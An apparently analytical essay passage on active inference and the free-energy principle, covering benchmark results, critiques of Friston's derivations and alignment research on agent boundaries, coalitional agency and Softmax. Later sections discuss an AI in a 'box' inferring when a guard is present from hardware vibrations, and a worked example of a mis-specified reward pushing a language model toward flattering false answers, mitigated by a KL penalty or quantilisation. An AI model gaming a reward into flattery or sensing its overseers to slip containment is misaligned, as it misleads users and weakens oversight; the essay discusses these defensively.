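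This is weak evidence that information-seeking improves performance. AERA estimates its uncertainty from the length of the language model's written description of what remains unknown. A version that did not explore also scored zero, but only because Liew had programmed the planner not to act without a hypothesis. With a model three times larger, the version without exploration solved one of five games. Liew also found that blind or repetitive actions could solve all 25 public games, ten of them in a single step, so scores on these games are a poor measure of how intelligently an agent explores. His competition entry scored 30%, but it used a conventional search through possible moves instead of AERA.

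*Tycho* (2026) takes a similar approach without presenting it as active inference. The agent writes a small program that models the game it is playing, and decides when to use actions to improve that model. If two candidate programs predict different results for a move, the agent can try the move to find out which one is wrong. This idea is also part of active inference, but an engineer can reach it by thinking about how to learn an unfamiliar game with few actions.

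### What would change a sceptic's mind

A convincing test of expected free energy (G) would compare agents that have the same world model, planner and computing budget, and differ only in how they score plans. One would maximise reward. Another would add a standard exploration bonus, with its size tuned on separate games. A third would minimise G, using a preference distribution that its designers fixed in advance. People with no stake in the result would choose and run the games. In some games, the rewards would be hard enough to find that an agent with no incentive to explore would rarely reach them.

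If the agent that minimised expected free energy (G) clearly performed best, Millidge's view that active inference has no practical advantage would be hard to maintain. Even if it only matched the agent with the tuned bonus, the result would have some value, because the designers would have got the same performance without tuning. AXIOM could not have shown this, because Heins and colleagues chose the weight on information gain by hand.

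A sceptic might also be impressed if a small Bayesian agent got a high verified score on ARC-AGI-3 and cost far less to run than a frontier model. That would be strong evidence for object-based models that grow as they learn. To credit expected free energy, researchers would still have to show that the score falls when they remove the information-gain term.

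## How limited the uptake is, and whether notation explains it

Poor results may explain why engineers who have tried active inference don't adopt it, but most AI researchers have never tried it. People commonly attribute this to the difficulty of Friston's papers, which did make many readers give up. However, several readers who understood the mathematics still saw little use for the theory, and critics have found mistakes in the parts that others found obscure.

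### Where the theory has spread

The literature on the free-energy principle has grown fast outside AI. Knight, Cordes and Friedman (2022), in *The Free Energy Principle & Active Inference*, searched Google Scholar for publications from 1990 to 2021 that mention either term and found 2,894 distinct records. They describe the growth since 2013 as exponential and liken it to the Cambrian explosion. All three list the Active Inference Institute as an affiliation, so they are hardly neutral, but the growth itself is easy to believe.

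The total is too high as a count of work on the theory, because the search also collected everything else Friston wrote in those years. He invented large parts of modern brain imaging, and the search begins about fifteen years before he proposed the principle, so many of the records probably have nothing to do with the principle. The search also combines all fields, so the total can't be used to estimate how much of the work belongs to machine learning.

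Knight and colleagues then looked more closely at 237 open-access papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The papers with the most citations per year are about psychosis, psychedelic drugs, emotion, Markov blankets and the embodied mind. Friston is an author of five of the top six. He is not among the five first authors with the highest average citations per year, so other people now lead much of the best-known work, usually with him as a co-author. But PubMed leaves out most machine-learning conference papers, so this sample would look much the same even if active inference were popular in machine learning.

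One could measure the neglect directly by counting the papers on the theory each year at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main machine-learning conferences, and dividing by the number of papers each conference accepted, since all three have grown enormously. The result would depend on the search terms. Searching for "free energy" would also return work on variational inference that doesn't draw on Friston, while "active inference" would miss papers on agents that use nearly the same mathematics under the name "control as inference". "Expected free energy" is probably the safest phrase, because few people outside the theory use it.

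Even a good count of names would miss ideas that the fields share, such as self-supervised learning. In *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes says that people very far from Friston's circle accept self-supervised learning as an account of the cortex. So machine-learning researchers already use much of what the theory contains, without having got it from Friston.

Anecdotal evidence suggests that alignment researchers have little interest in the free-energy principle. In 2022 Leventov wrote an introduction for LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, because he thought people there seldom mentioned active inference. Alexander's 2018 essay drew 44 comments there, but Sennesh wrote 13 of them, and the forum lists only three later posts that mention the essay. Kulveit, now the theory's clearest advocate in the field, commented once, to ask where he should post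 his comments. Alexander's own blog had more readers, so the thread understates the interest somewhat.

### Readers who gave up

Alexander, a psychiatrist, wanted to understand Friston's explanation of depression. He quotes an account of a journal club at Columbia University where 15 brain-imaging researchers, including three statisticians and two physicists, tried to understand Friston's 2010 review of the theory. The group held over $10 million in grants between them, but after an hour and a half they could not make sense of the paper. The organiser then asked a physicist at Princeton and two biologists elsewhere, also without success.

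Alexander thought part of the trouble was that people use "free energy" in at least four ways. It is a term in the equations for approximate Bayesian inference, but it can also mean any attempt to approximate Bayes' rule. In one interview Friston seemed to claim that reducing uncertainty is the only human motive, and elsewhere the phrase describes how a body keeps its temperature and heart rate within the range it needs to survive. Someone can accept the equation and still find the claim about motives absurd. Alexander also couldn't tell whether, under the theory, people seek accurate models, which would lead them to explore, or avoid surprise, which might keep them in bed.

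Friston has added to the confusion. In the same interview, he said that his group had started calling the free-energy principle "active inference" because that sounded less pretentious to non-mathematicians. That name then covers both a principle that no experiment could refute and a theory of action that might be false. Leventov, in the comments on *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, complains that even experts mix the two up when they talk.

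The most specific complaint in the comments on Alexander's essay came from a reader with the username jamii, who had talked to Friston after a guest lecture and then spent several days trying to apply the papers to a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown odds. He reported that few papers had concrete examples, and that those that did often skipped important steps or used inconsistent notation. He couldn't find any code for the game-playing examples. He was inclined to think that "the emperor has no clothes", but said he would look again if somebody produced a working program for a standard problem.

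The example he wanted is not hard to write down. Suppose that one machine pays out 60% of the time. Another pays out either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal odds, so its average is 50%. An agent that prefers to win on 75% of its pulls would score them as follows:

| | Chance of a win | Average log-preference | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known machine | 0.60 | −0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
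| Unknown machine | 0.50 | −0.84 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The agent favours the unknown machine, because what it would learn outweighs the lower chance of winning. If it preferred to win 99% of the time, the scores would be 1.85 and 1.94, and it would favour the known machine. This also answers jamii's question about how the agent balances exploring against using what it already knows, which depends on how strong the preference is. An example this short would have saved him days, and the early papers can fairly be criticised for not including one.

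Sennesh added that when he presented the material in March 2017 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, everyone there was "exactly as confused" as Alexander. MIRI's researchers work on logic and decision theory, so equations were unlikely to put them off. This is one speaker's memory of one talk, and the talk itself may have contributed to the confusion. But Sennesh could explain the theory well in writing. When he answered jamii, jamii called the reply much more informative than most of the papers. Sennesh said he had needed two years of struggling with the literature, after three years on related work in cognitive science.

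### Readers who understood it

Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the limited uptake, because machine-learning researchers should have had the least trouble with the mathematics. They routinely maximise the evidence lower bound, and the mathematics came from their field. A commenter on a blog post by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that Geoffrey Hinton introduced variational free energy to machine learning. The commenter adds that much of Friston's work grew out of the Helmholtz machine, a neural network that Hinton's group described in 1995.

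Schwarz, in *The lure of free energy*, finds Friston hard to read but calls the basic idea "quite simple" and explains it in a few paragraphs. Alexander later quoted the post at length. Schwarz understands the theory but rejects it, objecting above all to the idea that an organism's goals come from the states in which its kind is usually found. He points out that many insects have thousands of offspring, nearly all of which die very young, yet no insect tries to die. He adds that mating is rare, yet animals go to great lengths to do it.

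An insect might spend one hour of a 1,000-hour adult life mating and half of its life sitting still. If its preferences matched those frequencies, mating would have a surprise of 6.9 and sitting still a surprise of 0.7, so an insect that minimizes surprise would avoid mating. The usual reply to such objections, that ancestors who spent a long time in bad states left fewer descendants, doesn't help here, because all of the insect's ancestors mated and none spent long doing it. A theorist can give the insect a strong preference for mating because mating spreads its genes, but then the preference comes from natural selection and not from what is typical of the species.

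Schwarz also argues that the principle does not support any particular account of perception. For instance, a brain could approximate Bayes' rule by drawing random samples, without ever computing free energy. Its beliefs would still have low free energy, because any belief close to the correct one does.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI who had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, reacted similarly in the thread under Alexander's essay. Alexander had said he didn't understand how a probability distribution could be the same as a goal such as maximising paperclips. Christiano explained in a few lines that the goal can be written as a distribution in which each extra paperclip makes a possible world 10% more likely, or twice as likely if the agent wants paperclips badly.

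He then distinguished two procedures, both called minimising prediction error. In one, a person turns her desires into optimistic beliefs, such as that she will go running this evening, and then acts as she believes she will. Christiano thought this would produce the same behaviour as ordinary beliefs and desires, and was only a detail of how the brain might implement them. In the other, she plans her actions to reduce her future prediction errors, which might lead her to read a textbook or to lock herself in a dark room. He took Friston to mean the second procedure, which he said was far more complicated and unlike anything AI researchers use. He was sceptical of it, though he admitted his doubts came from watching people and from how implausible the story sounded, not from any knowledge of the field.

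Christiano warned that evidence for the optimistic-belief procedure is not evidence for the planning one. An experiment on arm movements, for example, does not by itself support the whole theory, because people may well move by predicting where their arms will be and still choose their careers in the ordinary way.

*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* quotes Byrnes's claim that reinforcement-learning practitioners "almost universally" don't find the active-inference perspective helpful. Christiano's comments also give a small test of this claim, since he was such a practitioner. He said that the link between inference and planning is useful and that AI researchers sometimes exploit it, but he saw no use for the rest. Leventov disputes most of what Byrnes wrote but does not deny the claim about practitioners. He replies that whether the perspective helps depends on the question,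 and that it helps with questions about goals and agency. Byrnes is probably right about people who build reinforcement learners, but confirming it would require a survey of practitioners who know the theory, since those who have never come across it can't have found it unhelpful.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents for alignment, raised no objection. She thanked Christiano and said that she finally understood what active inference was about. She then asked whether there had been any significant theoretical results about such methods since a 2012 paper by Rawlik and colleagues. Sennesh saved the reference, saying it must be the original paper on one of the methods, but nobody in the thread named any results. Her response supports both explanations. She hadn't understood the idea from the papers, and a few plain paragraphs were enough to interest her, but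 she then wanted theorems.

Alexander had also asked whether the principle, if true, would disprove the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher at Oxford, answered that it would not. He pointed out that the principle can explain both why someone eats sushi and why someone skips lunch, but he did not think this made it vacuous. He compared it to a weather model, which can forecast sun or snow but needs data such as pressure and wind speed before it predicts anything. The free-energy principle likewise needs a set of preferences. Someone who worries about AI with bad goals therefore has a good reason to put the principle aside, since it takes as given the preferences they are worried about.

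### What clearer writing changed

Much better material has appeared since 2018. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston published a free-to-read textbook in 2022. Gershman, Millidge and van Oostrum have each led papers that set out the mathematics carefully. Code is also easier to find, and Champion and colleagues reviewed six deep agents whose code is public. These developments more or less meet the conditions that jamii set for looking again.

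It is hard to say whether the textbook increased uptake. Knight and colleagues' count stops in 2021, before the textbook came out, and the literature was already growing quickly. The theory got more attention on the alignment forum in 2022 and 2023, when Leventov, Kulveit and Byrnes all wrote about it. But interest in alignment as a whole rose sharply in the same period, and one of the best-known of these pieces, by Byrnes, argued for ignoring the principle.

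The textbook also left some basic questions open. One forum reader who was struggling with it asked whether a probability in the equations belonged to the agent's own model or described the real world. A defender of the theory answered that it was the agent's, admitted that the book doesn't explain this well, and recommended a technical paper instead. He added that "A tale of two densities" was meant to clear up this confusion but had made it worse. That paper has the most citations per year of any in Knight and colleagues' sample. Leventov himself wrote in 2022 that he didn't know what "normative" meant in the textbook's description of the theory.

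A year after the textbook came out, the commenter on *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* who could find no textbook-style proof of the principle described a paper whose title had seemed to promise one. He found mostly prose, including a sentence to the effect that everything in a system that can change will change to minimise free energy. Beck conceded in the same discussion that the presentation is a big problem. He thinks it works in the wrong direction, because it starts with the physics of random systems and reaches beliefs only with difficulty. It could have started with information theory and put most of the physics in a footnote. A second problem, he said, is that the principle seems to add very little to reinforcement learning.

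By 2023 some readers had stopped giving the theory the benefit of the doubt. In the comments on *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, Leventov explained in a few plain sentences what the theory means by a goal. A commenter asked why one wouldn't simply use a utility function, and a few comments later called the whole thing "obscurantism". Leventov asked which part was obscure and got no direct answer. The question about utility functions was a good one, and it shows that the commenter had understood the explanation. The commenter's real complaint was that the new terms gained him nothing. By then he had also learned that Leventov had cited the DishBrain paper after only skimming it.

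In the same essay, Leventov says that alignment researchers also neglect modern control theory, and that their forum didn't have a tag for it. This counts against notation as the main cause, because engineers have taught control theory from clear textbooks for decades. If he is right, part of the explanation may be that few alignment researchers trained in fields where people think about agents in terms of feedback and stability. They would then have been slow to take up active inference however well Friston wrote.

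### Steps that the notation hid

Some passages were difficult because they left something out, which better notation would not have fixed. Charlie Steiner, another commenter under Alexander's essay, read one of Friston's short papers from 2009. He had no doubt that it proposed a definite model of perception and action, and he saw nothing tautological in it. But he found a lot of hand-waving where he wanted a reason to think the model was true. The paper cited the 2010 review for details, and when he skimmed the review for a derivation of the equations, he found none.

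"Reinforcement learning or active inference?", by Friston and others, is one of the most cited papers in Knight and colleagues' sample. It uses a standard problem in which a car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to back up the other side first to gain speed. The car climbs the hill by minimising surprise, which looks impressive because staying at the bottom would seem to be the least surprising thing it could do. Sennesh told Alexander's readers that this was "downright cheating", because the researchers first expose the car to the right movements and let it learn to expect them, then switch off the learning so the car can reduce its errors only by making those movements.

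That may be harsh, because the demonstration does show that expectations can drive action if they are held fixed. But a reinforcement learner has to discover how to climb the hill, whereas this car was shown how, so the paper does not compare two solutions to the same problem.

A technical phrase can also hide an assumption. Qiaochu Yuan, who gave up on Friston's paper about depression, was puzzled that it kept describing the mean and precision as "sufficient statistics", meaning numbers that capture everything relevant about a distribution. They do so for a bell-shaped curve, but not in general. Suppose I believe that a parcel is equally likely to come at 9 in the morning or 5 in the afternoon. The mean is 1 o'clock, when I am sure it won't come. Calling the mean and precision sufficient assumes that all the beliefs in question are bell-shaped, and a reader who doesn't know that will think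 he has misunderstood something.

Even the order of two symbols can reverse a result. A commenter called vV_Vv showed this with an agent that very slightly prefers one outcome to another, so its preferences are almost exactly 50/50. One action brings about the better outcome 99% of the time, and another does so 50% of the time. Weighting the logarithm of the preferred probabilities by the predicted probabilities gives the 99% action a slightly higher score. Weighting the logarithm of the predicted probabilities by the preferred probabilities gives the 99% action −2.31 and the 50% action −0.69, so the agent chooses the less reliable action. Christiano's explanation had used the first version, but vV_Vv said that inference normally uses the second. A reader who knows only that the agent "brings its predictions in line with its preferences" can't tell which version applies.

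The most serious case concerns the principle's own derivation. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai gave a counterexample to the central lemma of "Life as we know it", the most cited paper in Knight and colleagues' sample. The lemma was supposed to show that the inside of a system moves so as to improve its beliefs about the outside, but their counterexample meets the stated conditions and the lemma is false for it. They also showed that where the lemma holds, the belief already equals the correct posterior.

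This means that the divergence in the formula for F is always zero, so F equals the surprise. The system has no wrong belief to correct, so it isn't doing anything one would call inference. The lemma may still be useful, but it doesn't describe a cell gradually working out what surrounds it, which was the idea that had made the paper exciting.

Biehl and his co-authors also noticed that later papers make the belief depend on different variables, which changes its meaning. In the version that Ramstead and colleagues use, the belief depends on the average internal state for a given state of the blanket. The state of a cell's membrane would then fix the cell's "belief" about its surroundings, whatever the chemistry inside was doing at that moment. A reader who learned the symbols from an early paper would have no warning of this change. Biehl and his co-authors cautioned that such problems don't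 show that the general ideas are worthless.

Aguilera, Millidge and their colleagues tested the argument on about the simplest systems it could apply to, with weak connections and linear dynamics. They found that the required conditions held only for a narrow range of settings. They also found that one step in the argument treats the movement of a system's average state as if it were the average of its movements. The two are equal only if the system's history of interactions makes no difference, which would be implausible for an animal that learns. Millidge and two of his co-authors had worked within the theory for years, so trouble with the notation can't explain their critique.

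There has been a similar dispute over Markov blankets. A commenter on *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* said that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever derived one for a physical system, and that the argument needs several dozen assumptions. Another reader replied with a paper that measures how close a system comes to having a blanket. It found that the chance of finding one approaches certainty as systems grow more complex. This answers the doubt about whether blankets exist but makes them less useful to Beck, who wanted the blanket to mark where an agent stops. If almost any way of dividing a complex system gives a blanket, a blanket can't be used to identify which division is the agent.

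Ramstead and colleagues also defend the principle against the charge that Friston's school mistakes the map for the territory. Critics say a scientist may describe a cell as if it were doing inference, but it doesn't follow that the cell does any. Ramstead and colleagues reply that they distinguish two models. The first is the principle, which the scientist uses to model the cell. They count the cell itself as the second, because its inside reflects the statistics of its surroundings.

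Their defence relies on a weak sense of "belief", in which anything that estimates a quantity holds beliefs. Two things that affect each other will also carry information about each other. They accept that "estimator" might be a better word. With that change, the claim that every persisting thing has beliefs about its environment becomes the claim that every persisting thing carries some information about its environment, which hardly anyone would dispute or find exciting. The paper does not address the errors that Biehl and his co-authors reported, which concern whether the derivation works rather than what its terms mean.

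In *Making life & mind as clear as possible, but not clearer*, the neuroscientist Gomez-Marin worries about this slide from metaphor to mathematics to metaphysics. He thinks his field needs more theory, but fears that by "seeking to understand everything in principle, we may explain nothing in practice". The complaint applies much more to the free-energy principle than to active inference as a way to build agents, because an engineer who computes G for two slot machines doesn't rely on any of the disputed lemmas.

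### Is unclear writing a warning sign?

In the debate under *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, one participant said he didn't know enough neuroscience to judge between Byrnes and Leventov, so he would go by how they wrote. He argued that people who understand something can usually explain it simply, and that Byrnes was probably more reliable because he is easy to follow and the active-inference literature is not. Leventov answered that he trusts writing that cites its sources and shows some knowledge of philosophy, and that Byrnes's essay was readable but poorly argued.

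The participant's rule is a reasonable tie-breaker for someone who can't check the content, but it should change their judgment only a little. Suppose 60% of people who understand their subject write clearly, but only 20% of people who don't understand it do. A reader who gives an author a 50% chance of understanding the subject should lower that to 33% after finding the writing unclear. Ten more unclear papers by the same author would barely change that estimate, since a bad writer is unclear every time. Leventov's rule also has a weakness, because a paper can cite hundreds of sources and still contain a false lemma.

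One of Alexander's readers asked for historical cases of an important insight that looked as empty as the free-energy principle did to jamii. Nobody in the thread offered any, but the work of the mathematician Hermann Grassmann is a good one. His 1844 book anticipated much of linear algebra, but for decades hardly anyone managed to read it. Mathematicians accepted his ideas after others had restated and used them.

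Grassmann's case suggests judging a theory by what is left after someone else has explained it. Much of active inference passes this test. Sennesh, Christiano and Schwarz each explained the variational mathematics or the link between planning and inference in a few paragraphs, and nobody found these parts mysterious afterwards. The claims that a single quantity governs perception and action, and that every persisting thing performs inference, have done much worse, and their defenders have had to change the derivation or weaken the wording.

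Sennesh suggested that anyone who still has to read the papers ask what generative model each one assumes, what inference method it uses, and which predictions the system revises and which it acts to fulfil. In the example of the car in the valley, the answer to the last question is that the car acts to fulfil expectations that the authors had trained in and then frozen.

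## Whether alignment researchers have missed useful ideas

Alignment researchers could have ignored active inference without missing a useful idea. They missed one only if active inference supplied it and they didn't reach it another way. Kulveit told Filan he thinks that much of what people on alignment forums worked out about language models was "basically reinventing" active inference and predictive processing under other names. If he is right, alignment researchers already have those ideas and lost only the time they spent rediscovering them.

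### Where an agent ends

Friston uses Markov blankets to mark the boundary between a system and its surroundings, and some alignment researchers also want a way to define such boundaries. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, lists eight alignment problems that he thinks a better notion of a living system's boundary would help solve. They include confining an AI to a "box", getting it to accept correction, and limiting its side effects. He also expects boundaries to help people and AIs cooperate, because parties can agree on where a boundary lies more easily than on whose preferences should count.

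In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch splits the state of the world into the environment (E), the system's interior (V, for "viscera"), and a boundary with two parts. The passive part (P) carries influence inwards and the active part (A) carries it outwards. Real boundaries leak, so he measures the leaks in each direction:

infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

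The primes mark the next moment in time, and I is the mutual information that remains once we know the variables after the bar. Suppose an AI is meant to learn about the world only through a terminal. A guard is in the room half the time, at random, and the terminal doesn't show when. If the AI can't tell when the guard is there, infiltration is zero. If it can guess correctly 90% of the time from vibrations in its hardware, infiltration is about 0.37 nats.

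Critch calls such a boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket". He adds that a living system makes decisions that maintain its boundary and its decision-making. This lets him distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. When two single-celled paramecia exchange DNA, each opens its boundary to the other, but neither violates the other's as long as both open up through their own decision-making.

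This closely resembles Friston's cell, with its sensory and active states, but Critch built it from Judea Pearl's mathematics of causation rather than from Friston's work. He knew Friston's writing but found it "somewhat inscrutable" on what counts as a decision or an action. After his second draft he came across the textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, which contains a nearly identical diagram. Pearl also introduced the Markov blanket, in the 1980s, so what Critch and Friston share comes largely from Pearl.

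Critch rejects Friston's own contribution, the claim that the system minimises free energy. He says that many organisms settle for what is good enough, that organisms can bargain with each other to save energy for other goals, and that they persist because they keep themselves working as decision-makers, whether or not that minimises surprise. The bargaining point seems to confuse variational free energy, which measures surprise, with the energy in food. A defender could answer the point about persistence by saying that an organism which normally makes decisions would find it very surprising to stop. But then Critch's description still explains why organisms persist, and "surprise" is only another name for what he describes.

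In November 2023 Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, argued in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* that attempts to represent agents' boundaries with Markov blankets were "doomed". He credited the argument to Sam Eisenstat. It considers a model of the world in which each variable describes one small region of space at one moment, and a Markov blanket is a fixed set of these variables. If a grasshopper will jump left or right depending on what it sees, a blanket around the left landing spot misses it whenever it jumps right, and a blanket around both spots always contains some empty grass. Finding out which way it jumped doesn't help, because a blanket is defined by the probabilities before anyone looks. A model could instead include a variable for "the grasshopper, wherever it is", but building one requires a way to find the grasshopper, which is what the blanket was supposed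 to provide.

Demski no longer endorses the post, as he notes at the top. John Wentworth, who has also worked on Markov blankets, had replied that the variables in a blanket need not be fixed regions. They can be quantities such as the temperature of the grasshopper's skin, wherever the skin is. Demski accepted that he had made an unnecessary assumption. In an earlier conversation, reproduced in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, he had said that active inference makes "the same Markov-blanket mistake". His change of mind presumably removes that objection to Friston too.

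The exchange still left Critch with a problem. He needs to know which variables carry influence inwards and which carry it outwards, but a quantity that moves with the skin has no obvious place in a physical model of cause and effect. Wentworth agreed that the simplest version of the idea doesn't specify where the agent is. One possible repair is to write a second causal model with variables for things like skin and grasshoppers, and to check that changing a variable in it has the same effects as making the matching change in the physical model.

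Even a boundary that moves with the thing it encloses does not distinguish agents from other objects. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* concedes that a rock also has a reasonably clear boundary. Critch's measures of how much a boundary leaks also depend on what happens to occur. In still air, a soap bubble keeps its inside and outside apart about as well as a steel ball does. We can distinguish them by asking what would happen if someone poked them, but that question belongs more to Pearl's theory of interventions than to Friston's theory.

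Alignment researchers therefore didn't miss this idea. They have argued about it in some detail, mostly using Pearl's tools, but nobody seems to have turned it into a working safety method yet.

### Agents made of agents

Kulveit has spent years on a different idea. In 2018 he described human values as the product of many interacting parts of the mind, each of which makes predictions. He later told Filan how such values might have arisen. Simple animals already had circuits for controlling things like body temperature and food, and he compares these circuits to 50,000 lines of code. Evolution then added a general-purpose predictor and connected it to them. DNA may have room to specify seeking food, mates and perhaps status, but not a career. The predictor learns the rest, and some of what it learns to expect then works as a goal. On this account, people want different things largely because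 they have had different experiences, including different languages and cultures.

If Kulveit is right, there may be no single answer to what a person wants. Someone might set her alarm for six, then switch it off when it rings and go back to sleep. An AI that tries to learn her preferences from her behaviour will probably treat one of these actions as a mistake. But if each action expresses a different part of her mind, her behaviour shows only which part was in control at the time.

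This is a useful warning, but others had reached it without active inference. Marvin Minsky described the mind as a collection of simpler agents in *The Society of Mind* in 1986, and economists have long modelled a person as several selves with conflicting interests. Byrnes, who rejects Friston's principle, also divides the brain into older circuits that supply drives and a cortex that learns from experience.

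Kulveit's later work is about how agents can combine into larger ones, as people do in companies and countries. In *Hierarchical Agency*, he calls the lack of good mathematics for this "a critical missing piece" of alignment. He wants a theory in which the whole is the same kind of object as its parts. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract would not qualify, because a contract isn't an agent. The theory must also describe real situations and represent the agents' intentions.

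Kulveit, the field's clearest advocate of active inference, wants such a theory from it more than anything else, but he says that as far as he knows the mathematics doesn't exist. Active inference looks like a natural source for the theory because Friston applies the same equations to a cell and to the animal that contains it.

Richard Ngo, who left OpenAI to do independent research, is looking for a "scale-free" theory, one that holds for parts of a mind, whole people and countries. He considers active inference and expected utility maximisation the two best theories of agency available. Expected utility theory takes an agent's beliefs and goals as given, and he likes active inference because it describes how they form.

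Ngo objects that active inference has no account of goals competing inside one agent. When parts of a predictive hierarchy disagree, the standard method takes an average weighted by confidence. Suppose one part of a person's mind predicts eight hours of work tomorrow, and another part, three times as confident, predicts four. The average is five hours. If the first part claimed nine times its real confidence, the average would rise to seven. Since these predictions also steer what the person does, each part gains influence by exaggerating its confidence.

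In Ngo's proposal, the parts bet on their beliefs in a prediction market, so parts that exaggerate lose money and influence. The parts also bid in auctions for the right to carry out a plan, and vote on which values to pursue. These mechanisms come from economics and decision theory, and Demski helped develop the auction.

Ngo draws on active inference, but only to a limited extent. He reaches what he calls "coalitional agency" in two ways. He starts with an active-inference agent and gives its parts these mechanisms, and he also starts with several utility maximisers and asks what they would agree to become. A separate post, *Coalitional agency*, starts instead from Nick Bostrom's argument that agents with very different goals will all try to protect the goals they have. Ngo says that he is "honestly pretty confused" about how minimising expected free energy works, so he seems to have adopted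 active inference's hierarchy of beliefs and goals but not its rule for choosing actions.

He describes the work as vague and tentative, and one commenter pointed out an obvious difficulty, which is that evolution works differently at different scales. A person's heart and liver survive or die together, so they have almost no reason to compete, but two employees of one company can fare very differently. A theory that applied in the same way to both would have to explain why bodies hold together so much better than companies do.

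### Softmax and organic alignment

Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming site Twitch who was briefly chief executive of OpenAI, started Softmax with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin. In his first interview about the company, Shear told Core Memory that the same principles govern the alignment of ant colonies, human teams and cells in a body. In what the founders call "organic alignment", individuals who depend on one another come to share the goal of keeping the group healthy, while each keeps its own role, as muscle and liver cells do.

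Softmax's *Align to flourish* contrasts this with "hierarchical" alignment, in which people give an AI rules or orders. Orders fail when the person giving them is wrong, and the company argues that a more capable AI will run into such cases more often. Control would then work best while the AI is weak, which is when control matters least. The company expects organic alignment to improve with intelligence, because a smarter agent is better at learning its role in the group.

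It is unclear how much of this comes from active inference. According to Softmax's *Who we are*, Goldstein brought the idea of organic alignment into the company's research. He had studied cell signalling, bioelectricity and the simplest forms of cognition in the biologist Michael Levin's laboratory. Softmax has also listed Dalton Sakthivadivel, who has written with Friston, among its collaborators. But the company's methods come from reinforcement learning. *Align to flourish* describes simulations in which many reinforcement learners share a simple game world, and doesn't mention active inference or free energy.

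Goldstein is now a board member and "founder emeritus". Softmax's staff biographies don't mention active inference, and neither do the titles and summaries in its *Essays and research*.

So far, Softmax has mostly produced an environment for running tests. In its game Cogs vs Clips, a team of agents gets one collective score, and its members have to learn shared conventions to do well. The game should show whether agents can learn to cooperate, but they learn from a score that the designers chose, so they may work well together for points without caring about anyone outside the team.

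A reader raised more basic objections in the comments on *Alignment first, intelligence later*. People align with one another organically, the reader said, and have still ended up with Stalin and Mao. A group of well-aligned AIs might also come to see humans as parasites on the group instead of members of it. The reader had found nothing by Softmax that addressed either risk. Cooperation can break down in biology too, even among the cells of one body, as in cancer.

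Organic alignment therefore isn't a missed idea either. A company is working on it, it draws more visibly on biology and reinforcement learning than on Friston, and nobody has yet shown that it makes an AI safer.

### Keeping an AI from optimising too hard

Millidge's suggestions are closer to current practice. He thinks many alignment worries stem from an AI ignoring or misjudging its uncertainty, especially about what its goals should be. One such worry is that an AI will optimize a flawed measure of success so hard that the measure stops tracking what people wanted.

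Suppose that the true values of an AI's possible plans follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the AI sees only a score with some error in it. If the errors also follow a bell curve, its best estimate of a plan's value is

score / (1 + variance of the error)

A familiar plan scores 3, with an error variance of 0.25, so its estimated value is 2.4. A very strange plan scores 6, but the measure is much less reliable for strange plans, so the error variance is 4 and the estimated value is only 1.2. The AI picks the familiar plan. If it wrongly believed that the strange plan's score was just as reliable, it would estimate that plan's value at 4.8 and choose it. The protection therefore depends on knowing where the measure is unreliable, and an AI has the least evidence about that for plans unlike any it has seen.

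Millidge also thinks Bayesian mathematics is the best way to express methods that deliberately stop short of full optimisation. One such method is quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed at MIRI in the mid-2010s. A quantiliser starts with a distribution of ordinary actions and picks at random from, say, the best-scoring 1%. Millidge suggests that such methods are easier to understand with a divergence objective, in which an agent matches a distribution instead of maximising a score.

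AI companies already use an objective of this kind. When they train a language model on human feedback, they commonly maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If p₀ is the original model's distribution of answers, q is the new one, and r is the reward, then

E_q[r] − KL[q || p₀] = −KL[q || p*] + constant

where p* is proportional to p₀ × e^r. Training with the penalty is therefore the same as matching the target p*.

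Suppose the original model gives a flattering but false answer once in 10,000 times, and the reward mistakenly scores it 5 points above every other answer. The ideal policy would always flatter without the penalty, but only about 1.5% of the time with it. If the mistake were 10 points, the rate with the penalty would rise to 69%. A quantiliser that picks from the top 1% would flatter 1% of the time however large the mistake was, though it would also gain less when the reward was right.

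These ideas are useful, but alignment researchers had already found them. Taylor's work came out of decision theory, the penalty is closely related to control as inference, and Stuart Russell had argued for years that an AI should stay uncertain about what people want. Millidge adds a common explanation of why these ideas work. He says alignment researchers don't appreciate the Bayesian view of decisions enough. That may be true, but they can learn that view without learning active inference.

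### The author of "Simulators"

The clearest case of independent discovery is the simulator view of language models. In a comment on Kulveit's 2023 essay about simulators, Janus said they had known nothing of active inference or predictive processing when they wrote "Simulators", and had since merged those ideas with the simulator view. Janus also agreed with Kulveit's translation between the two sets of terms.

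Neuroscientists studying brains and Janus, a writer studying GPT models, arrived at a similar picture without copying each other. This could support the theory, since such agreement is more likely if the picture is accurate. It could equally be evidence that nobody needed the theory, since Janus got there without it.

Both readings are partly right, because they concern different parts of the theory. Friston's theory and "Simulators" share the idea that a system which learns to predict its input can end up with a rich model of whatever produces that input. Agreement between two groups is some evidence for this idea, but the groups were not fully independent, since the neuroscientists and the people who built language models both drew on earlier machine-learning work on generative models. The agreement is not evidence for or against Friston's larger claims, such as that one quantity governs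 both perception and action, because "Simulators" didn't make them.

Janus went further and said that someone could plausibly have predicted much of the history of biological and artificial intelligence from the fact that self-supervised prediction needs little design and gives large returns, though that claim is easier to make in hindsight.

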